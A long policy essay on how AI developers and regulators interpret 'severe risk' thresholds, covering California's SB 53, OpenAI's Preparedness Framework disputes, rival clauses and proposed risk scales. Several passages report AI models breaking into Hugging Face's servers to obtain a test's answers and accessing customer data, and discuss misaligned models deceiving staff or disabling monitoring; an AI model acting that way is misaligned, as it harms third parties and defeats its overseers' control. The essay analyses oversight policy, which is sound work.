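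Companies also face lawsuits. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, according to Boone. These cases are too recent to show whether liability makes a developer interpret "severe risk" more strictly. Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. If a safeguard removed the risk for $1 billion, society would gain $4 billion on average, but the company would lose at least $500 million by paying for it.

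Investors have the same problem, since they can lose only what they put in. There is no well-documented case of investors persuading a developer to lower a threshold or widen its definition of severe risk.

Staff are better informed because some of them run the tests. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people the law protects. An engineer outside that group would take a greater risk by reporting that colleagues had reinterpreted a threshold.

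Customers might demand safer models, but they can also press for weaker safeguards. The US Department of Defense has been in conflict with Anthropic since February 2026, after a disagreement in contract negotiations. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the government retaliated against AI companies for holding "red lines" on how their technology could be used.

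Most of the evidence that outside pressure works is about safeguards, not definitions. The closest thing to an exception is Anthropic's minor clarification of its AI research threshold after readers' comments.

### Competition between governments

Many governments want their own country's developers to lead. Suppose two countries each host a leading developer. A lax reading of "severe risk" lets a country's developer release its model early, which is worth 10 units to that country, but the added danger does 8 units of harm to each country. If only one government adopts the lax reading, its country gains 2 and the other loses 8. If both do, each country loses 6. Each country is better off with the lax reading whatever the other does, so both governments may choose it, even though both countries would do better if they agreed to be strict.

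One reason for international agreements on AI safety, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals, is that competition between states could otherwise lead to neglect of safety. If an agreement leaves its main terms open to interpretation, each government can let its developer release early and still claim to comply, so the problem returns.

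American states also have a financial motive to avoid strict AI rules. According to CSIS, the federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. California sued OpenAI anyway, so this pressure does not always deter states.

The best reply is that governments also fear what the models can do. The Trump administration took office promising not to interfere with the industry, yet in June 2026 it restricted two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, despite competition with China. But a government that acts against a threat to its own country may do less about a threat to others. CSIS describes the restriction as a ban on access by people who were not US citizens, which could have served national advantage as well as safety.

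### Harm beyond the border

If the English courts were wrong about *The Little Red Schoolbook*, the people who lost most were a British publisher and British schoolchildren. A country usually lives with most of the consequences of its own laws, though in some Strasbourg cases the people most affected were outsiders, such as the migrants sent back to Belarus.

A company has no territory, so the closest equivalent to harm within a state's borders is harm to the company itself and to its customers, who at least chose to deal with it. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, but they also got into the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and accessed five customer datasets. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public "should not be forced to bear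 the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments.

A severe AI risk can extend far beyond a government's territory. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would suffer about 4 per cent of the deaths in an evenly spread pandemic. If its government counted only its own citizens when deciding whether a model's risk was acceptable, it would ignore about 96 per cent of the harm. Governments have a better case for latitude over the many everyday uses of AI whose harm stays within one country, such as the harm from a faulty system for assessing welfare claims.

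### Mistakes that can be undone

Deference is less dangerous when someone can correct a mistake later, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it ruled for Christine Goodwin after years of deferring to the United Kingdom.

Developers can often correct a mistake with a model that runs on their own servers by adding a filter, restricting access or withdrawing the model. An overcautious decision is usually even easier to reverse. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after OpenAI began its limited preview. But delay has drawbacks too. Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help, so holding it back could slow down the people trying to fix those flaws.

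An overly lax decision may be permanent, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's plan for reviewing advanced models would exempt lower-cost "open" ones. The exemption may be reasonable if those models are much less capable, but if officials underestimate one, they won't be able to withdraw it.

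Mistakes can also be hard to notice. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. Small changes to a test's prompts can alter the results significantly, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. A developer may therefore not learn that it set a threshold too high until the harm occurs. This favours a one-way rule like the one in *Engel*, which allows stricter readings but not laxer ones.

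### Who can overrule a developer

The main AI laws give people whom a developer has put at risk no right comparable to an individual's right to complain to the European Court.

| Place | Who can reject a developer's reading | Who can start a case | Action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A court | Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, though some employees can report dangers | The state has sued OpenAI, apparently under other laws |
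| New York | The Department of Financial Services or a court, from 1 January 2027 | The department and the Attorney General | None, because the Act is not yet in force |
| European Union | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a complaint or alert | No widely reported decision |

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems have a formal right to complain about that model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. Anyone else can write to the AI Office, but the Act gives them no equivalent right to complain about these models.

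California has gone furthest in practice. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts do not mention SB 53, although a breach of it could in principle count as an unlawful practice.

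The nuisance claim may matter more for interpretive latitude. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards. If a court agrees, it will in effect have judged whether the safeguards were adequate, which SB 53 does not expressly provide for, and a developer could then be held liable even if it followed its own framework.

The fines might be small. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the state brought the case only after a real cyberattack.

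Other outsiders have had to improvise ways to challenge developers. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) reports that four nonprofits have asked a court to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. The nonprofits may struggle to show that a danger to everyone has injured them in particular, a problem an applicant in Strasbourg would also face.

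### The US government's unpublished criteria

A supervisor strong enough to reject a developer's reading can also make arbitrary decisions. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 telling national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would also design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model needed review. A review could last up to 30 days, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

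Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases.

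The administration finished the framework around 1 August but has not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it a month later. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had seen the rules but open-source developers were largely left out.

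Outsiders may not be able to infer the criteria from test results either. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the government's own testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly uses "unspecified criteria" to block releases. The law professor Rozenshtein called the letter that imposed the export controls on Anthropic "standardless".

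There is a reasonable case for the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends the planned benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. Some secrecy also makes sense, because a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the appeal procedure.

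The legal basis is also doubtful. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked support in a statute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found that the export-control rules would have to be stretched to apply. In 2025, the same administration had rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

The European Court would probably object before it considered any margin of appreciation. In the thalidomide case, it held that a restriction has no basis in law unless people can find the rule and reasonably foresee what it requires. That judgment does not bind the United States, but its reasoning applies to any supervisor. Developers cannot follow a standard they have not seen, nor can the public tell whether officials are applying an unseen standard equally.

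The government also had its own interests when it restricted Anthropic's models, because it was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California later ruled that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat. Courts can therefore overrule the government as well as developers. But that case concerned the label, not the criteria for releasing models. A small developer that has never seen those criteria would find it much harder to prove that officials misapplied them.

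## Disputes in which developers read their own commitments

Developers' safety frameworks are mostly public, unlike the criteria behind the US government's decisions, so when a company interprets its framework in its own favour, anyone can compare that interpretation with the text. Critics did this with OpenAI twice in 2026, over a coding model in February and over the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

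### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" for cyber capability, the first of its models to get that rating. According to the accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do everything the High level describes, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its safeguards against misuse by customers as a precaution.

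The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework provides for. These safeguards guard against a misaligned model inside OpenAI, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. If such a model is also good at hacking, it might disable the monitoring that should catch it. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to a model that has long-range autonomy as well as hacking skill, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both positions five days after the release.

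OpenAI explained its reading in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The disputed passages are in the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, and each side can find some support in them.

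| Passage in the framework | In favour of OpenAI's reading | In favour of the critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| The column on risks describes models that could bypass monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Without autonomy, the danger that the safeguards address is absent | The passage describes a danger and sets no condition on the duty |
| The column on safeguards requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so they depend on the risk | The drafters wrote one limit into the duty and left autonomy out |
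| A list of ways to show that a misaligned model is safe enough includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Autonomy clearly matters to how much protection a model needs | A company should make this argument in its report on safeguards, not use it to skip the report |
| The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any category | This is a response to autonomy, so it assumes that the model has it | A High rating alone triggers the report |

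The critics' reading fits the text better, mainly because the framework already had a place for OpenAI's argument. If the company thinks a model cannot act alone, it can say so in a safeguards report, with evidence, for its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, to assess. On OpenAI's reading, nobody has to write that report until someone has established that the model is autonomous. Gerards and Senden saw the same problem in a state that defines "artistic expression" to exclude painting in traffic. In both cases, the justification becomes part of the definition, which shifts the burden of proof from the company or state to its challengers.

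OpenAI's reading is not absurd, however. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes would be bad at sabotage, so it would be odd to spend heavily on guarding against it. If a reasonable reader could read the commitment this way, OpenAI was exercising latitude and did not clearly breach it.

The way OpenAI applied its own reading is harder to defend. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some results in the system card pointed towards autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took its performance as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by the security lab Irregular,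 which required planning and recovery from errors.

OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out. Without a robust test, it could hardly rule out long-range autonomy either, yet it assumed the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, then even on its own reading it would have needed safeguards against misalignment, which it was not ready to provide in full. It conceded in the system card that its internal monitoring, which did not check activity in real time, would have been inadequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

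The two abilities also overlap by definition. The framework describes long-range autonomy as enough to carry out something such as a cyberattack without human direction. One of the two ways to reach High for cyber is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and a model that reaches High this way very nearly has long-range autonomy already. OpenAI's extra condition would therefore mainly affect models that reach High the other way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The company had not ruled out either ability.

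### What SB 53 does about a disputed reading

The Midas Project argued that the release also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's November lawsuit arose instead from the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53 would only partly protect OpenAI's reading. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably cover OpenAI's statement that it had complied, even if a court later disagreed. But the duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court that preferred the critics' reading could find a violation even if OpenAI had been sincere.

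A court would first have to decide how to read an unclear framework. In contract law, judges often read ambiguous text against the party that drafted it. The state could argue for the same approach, though a framework is not a contract and the company did not negotiate it with anyone.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy to the duty before it released the model, and publishing its reasons for the change. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. Since May 2026, OpenAI has kept its legal duties in a document separate from the Preparedness Framework, which would make a similar complaint about the framework harder to bring under SB 53.

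### Whether the Hugging Face breach was "Critical"

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. The models were the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests so that the test would measure their full ability.

"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

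Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety experts thought the models had crossed this line. Johnston said "a plain reading of it would say yes", since the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the breach might not have involved the most serious kind of flaw. The word "many" also complicates the question, since a single break-in does not show what a model could do to many systems.

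The wording about novel strategies fits the breach better. The models had the narrow goal of solving a test and worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. In its disclosure, OpenAI concluded that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". It could still argue that a novel path does not amount to a novel strategy, or that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target. It might also point out that several models took part, whereas the framework rates models individually.

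When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report, but made none of these arguments. A week after the disclosure, the company said its internal safety bodies would review the incident under the framework once its investigation was complete.

The company later gave an indirect answer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that the prototype had not received that rating either. Neither announcement explained why the break-in fell short of the Critical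 level. OpenAI had tightened its controls for Astra as soon as it could not rule out that level. By that standard, the prototype would have been a strong candidate for tighter controls too, since it had already helped to attack a real company.

A Critical rating might have changed less than the critics assumed, because OpenAI stopped a good deal of work without one. It deactivated the prototype and locked researchers out of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. New monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, while the framework sets a condition for ending a Critical halt. That condition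 is fairly weak because OpenAI writes the safeguard standards itself, although another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

Astra's rating gives OpenAI's strict reading some support. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Johnston had suggested that the threshold might require serious flaws of this kind. If the earlier models could not find such flaws, OpenAI had a consistent reason to rate those models lower under the wording about severity. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the Critical threshold for sounding "extremely high", but Astra reached it.

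The breach also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the models in the breach reportedly worked on their own for days. If so, OpenAI's reading of the framework would call for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that a test is not a "deployment". It had turned off its usual protections on purpose to measure the models' abilities, and it later concluded from retrospective testing that those protections would have prevented the breach. But the critics' reading might not have prevented it, because OpenAI might have turned the protections off for the test under either reading.

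In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which models used tools. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This resembles what the critics had said the framework already required in February, but OpenAI introduced it as a new policy.

### Why the breach fell outside California's reporting rule

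SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the attack, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators, according to Mission Local.

Another part of the law's definition of a reportable incident might have given the state more latitude to include this one. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not escape, so the incident might have met the first condition. But breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have had to show the greater risk. Officials interpret standards too, and here the state did not read the law broadly enough to cover an incident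 that its drafters had not foreseen.

### Clauses about rivals

A company can avoid arguing over what its framework means by writing flexibility into the text. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own safeguard requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

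Fortune reported that the revision split safety experts. Its article took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, letting OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires but not drop them.

OpenAI's reason is that its own caution can achieve less once a rival's careless release has raised the danger for everyone. If anyone can get dangerous help from another company's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model will inconvenience honest customers and stop few attackers.

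The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks when several companies use the same reasoning. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 5 per cent. If OpenAI then loosened its safeguards, it might add only 0.2 percentage points, which it could reasonably call insignificant. But if five companies did the same, they would add one percentage point, as much as the total risk before the rival's release. The promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because it ties each company's safeguards to those of the least careful one. Benvenisti had a similar worry about European consensus, which lets governments that neglect a group keep the common standard low.

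### Revisions under pressure

Anthropic dealt with the same problem by revising its commitment in February 2026. It limited its own plans to measures it would take whatever its competitors did, because it could not commit to more ambitious ones alone.

That reason has some force, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, companies with weaker safeguards may release the same dangerous abilities to the public. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. Anthropic was at least open about changing its promise, since readers can see the change in the new policy. In February, readers of OpenAI's framework had to find a note in a system card to learn how the company interpreted it.

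OpenAI was late to revise its framework by its own standard. In April 2025, it said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still planning the update. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the model's Critical designation. OpenAI had spent several weeks before the release strengthening and testing safeguards, but it was drafting new rules because of Astra while still deciding how to treat the model.

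### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

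The scores measure how much evidence companies have given the public, so a company that scores zero on security may still protect its weights well but not disclose how. The Seoul Commitment Tracker's grades also depend largely on what outsiders can see.

Scores of this kind are a poor guide to how developers interpret their promises, because the people who write the rubric decide what each promise means before they grade anyone. A grader checking in January 2026 whether OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for models with High cyber capability would have found the requirement in the framework's table and awarded the point. OpenAI's narrower reading became public only in February, when the company had a model to which the requirement might apply.

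### Telling a fair reading from a hollow one

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about a developer's reading of its own commitment.

One test of a company's reading of its own commitment is whether the company published that reading before it needed it. OpenAI published its autonomy condition on the day it released the model that benefited from it. Late publication doesn't prove bad faith, since drafters sometimes notice an ambiguity only when a real case arises. But nobody can tell whether the company would have read the text the same way with nothing at stake. Early publication doesn't make a reading sound, because a company can publish a very weak one years in advance.

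A company that always reads its commitments in its own favour is probably biased, though a single favourable reading proves little. If ten unclear questions could each equally well have gone either way, an unbiased company would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling them all in its own favour. Few real questions are so evenly balanced, and outsiders rarely see all of them. OpenAI's record is mixed and includes decisions against its own interests. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had reached that level, and it delayed Astra at considerable expense.

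**Would the company accept the reading from a rival?** OpenAI may face this question in practice, because its clause about rivals could let it lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model without comparable ones. Suppose another developer released a model with High cyber capability, left out safeguards against misalignment, and explained that the model had not shown autonomy, though the developer had no robust test for it. If OpenAI counted this as a release without comparable safeguards, it would be rejecting the argument it made for GPT-5.3-Codex. If it accepted the explanation, it could not use the missing safeguards as a reason to lower its own.

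A commitment is empty if the company could explain away every result. OpenAI's autonomy condition came close to this in February, because the company had named no score or behaviour that would satisfy it. A commitment that has never been triggered is not necessarily empty, since the danger may not have arisen yet, but the company should be able to describe in advance the evidence that would make it act.

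| Reading or clause | Published before the company needed it? | Has it cost the company anything? | Acceptable from a rival? | Can a result trigger the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards only with long-range autonomy | No | No, it removed a duty | Doubtful without a test of autonomy | In principle, but OpenAI had not defined one |
| Strict reading of "Critical" | The threshold, yes; the reason the breach fell short, no | Yes, for Astra | Hard to judge without that reason | Yes, as Astra showed |
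| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Yes | No, it can only loosen requirements | Yes, but risks add up if many companies use it | Yes, but the safeguards may be weaker |

The question about triggers deserves the most weight, because a company could do well on the other three even if its duty never applied. It could publish a threshold that is impossible to reach years ahead, accept the same threshold from its rivals, and point to the money it spends on testing for it. The question about triggers is also the easiest of the four to ask a developer before a dispute begins. In February, someone could have asked OpenAI how many hours of unaided work would count as long-range autonomy.

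## Floors, published reasons and outside review

Developers have little reason to spell out in advance what would trigger their safety duties unless a law or a supervisor makes them. In 2026 legislators, advocacy groups and some developers proposed ways to require this while leaving companies room for judgement. The proposals differ in which decisions they would take away from developers, such as how to define terms or when to revise a framework.

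### A shared scale of danger

The British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee think decisions about acceptable AI risk must "rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute considers a model more dangerous than its developer does.

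A British definition would have limited reach because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledges in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Regulators within the UK might also interpret the definition in different ways. The committee found that many of them deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them.

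*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper, would fix required safeguards as well as the definition. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each. The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which require stronger containment for work on more dangerous microbes.

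Under that scheme the government would define the danger, draw the thresholds and choose the safeguards. Someone would still have to place each model on the scale, and this is harder for AI than for microbes. A known virus keeps much the same properties for years, so laboratories can rely on an earlier classification. Every new AI model needs a fresh assessment, and a released model can become more dangerous when users find better ways to get results from it.

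Experience in software security suggests that people using the same scale will often disagree. Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) reports that when 59 CVSS users rated flaws from an earlier survey again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings the second time. These users had no money at stake, whereas a developer whose rating decides whether it can sell a model has a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible scores.

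AI companies now want a similar scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale when it put Claude Fable 5 back on the market. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to write it. On a scale like this, one pasted sentence that unlocks every forbidden topic should score far higher than a trick that takes an expert a week and produces a single answer.

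A shared jailbreak score would make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious failure of its safeguards as minor. But a score alone wouldn't require the company to act, and the company could still set its own thresholds for how dangerous a model may be. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) found that those thresholds varied between developers and left a common baseline as an open question. The industry has therefore made more progress towards agreeing on how to rate safeguard failures than on where to set these thresholds.

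Scales also go out of date. CVSS has gone through four main versions since 2005, and an AI scale would need revision much more often. The American proposal allows six months to write the first version, and Anthropic published five versions of its own framework in about that time in 2026. Until the agencies revised the scale, developers would again decide for themselves how to treat any danger it omitted. Scheduled reviews would shorten those gaps but not prevent them.

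### A floor that only rises

Another option is to let developers write their own frameworks but set a minimum that every framework must meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed this in the federal blueprint it published in August 2026. The blueprint would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

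Each company's framework would have to address five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The company would choose thresholds based on how a model behaves or scores in tests, and explain why those tests are good enough. After the first round of frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards and update them periodically. No update could reduce the public's margin of safety. Congress would write the five dangers into law, so neither a company nor the regulator could drop one the way OpenAI dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

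Unlike SB 53, the blueprint expressly provides for adequacy review as well as compliance review. ARI would eventually let private firms do much of the compliance review, because they would be checking a developer's conduct against a fixed text. The government would always decide whether a framework is good enough, since that decision also shapes the next set of standards. If the government and a developer disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would stop further development or deployment until they had settled the question. By contrast, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex when critics disputed its safeguards.

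A floor that can never fall could lock in outdated technical requirements as safety methods improve. ARI addresses this by protecting the margin of safety and letting the technical requirements change. Suppose a standard requires filters that miss no more than 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a company adds account monitoring that stops nine out of ten of the requests its filters miss. The company could then loosen its filters until they missed 5 in 100. This would inconvenience fewer honest customers, and only 1 in 200 dangerous requests would get through both defences. The regulator could allow the change, but only if it trusted the figure of nine out of ten, because an attacker who had studied both defences might get past the monitoring far more often.

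The rule could also lead officials to set standards low because they know they can't reverse them, especially in the first round, when they have the least evidence. ARI's whole scheme, including the floor, would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The threshold of 10^26 operations could leave out efficient but dangerous models, although ARI would require the regulator to review that number regularly and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

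### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Banking regulators have measured how far banks disagree about the risk of the same loans. There is no comparable measurement of how far AI developers would disagree about the danger of the same model. Under the international Basel rules, large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, if their national supervisor approves the model. Those estimates determine the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to that total. A bank that estimates less risk therefore needs less capital, which usually makes it more profitable.

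The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, tested the system in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013). It asked 32 large international banks for their estimates of risk on loans to governments, other banks and companies, including many of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were.

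Because of those differences, a bank whose capital would equal 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets under typical estimates could report as little as 8 per cent or as much as 12 per cent using the most extreme banks' estimates, without any change in its loans or capital. Of the 32 banks, 22 were within one percentage point of the 10 per cent benchmark. But the most cautious bank would need about 50 per cent more capital than the most lenient one to report the same ratio on the same loans.

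That spread may have causes other than self-interest. Governments and large companies seldom default, so the banks had few past losses to learn from. The committee found that differences between national supervisors also contributed. In a broader comparison of more than 100 banks, it attributed up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights to differences in what the banks owned.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), a study of German banks, found stronger evidence of bias. Loans that banks made under their own models had lower official risk estimates than loans under the standard method, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on the modelled loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the official estimates implied.

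Supervisors had approved these models, so outside approval did not prevent the problem. In December 2017 the Basel Committee added an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets now can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the total calculated with regulators' standard method, however low the bank's own estimate is.

Suppose the standard method gives a bank €60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own models give €30 billion. If the bank has to hold capital equal to 10 per cent of these assets, it needs €6 billion under the standard method and €3 billion under its own models. The output floor raises the second figure to €4.35 billion. The bank still benefits from what it knows about its borrowers, but its models can lower the requirement by at most 27.5 per cent. The committee also set minimum values for some of the inputs to banks' models and stopped banks from using their own models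 for certain risks.

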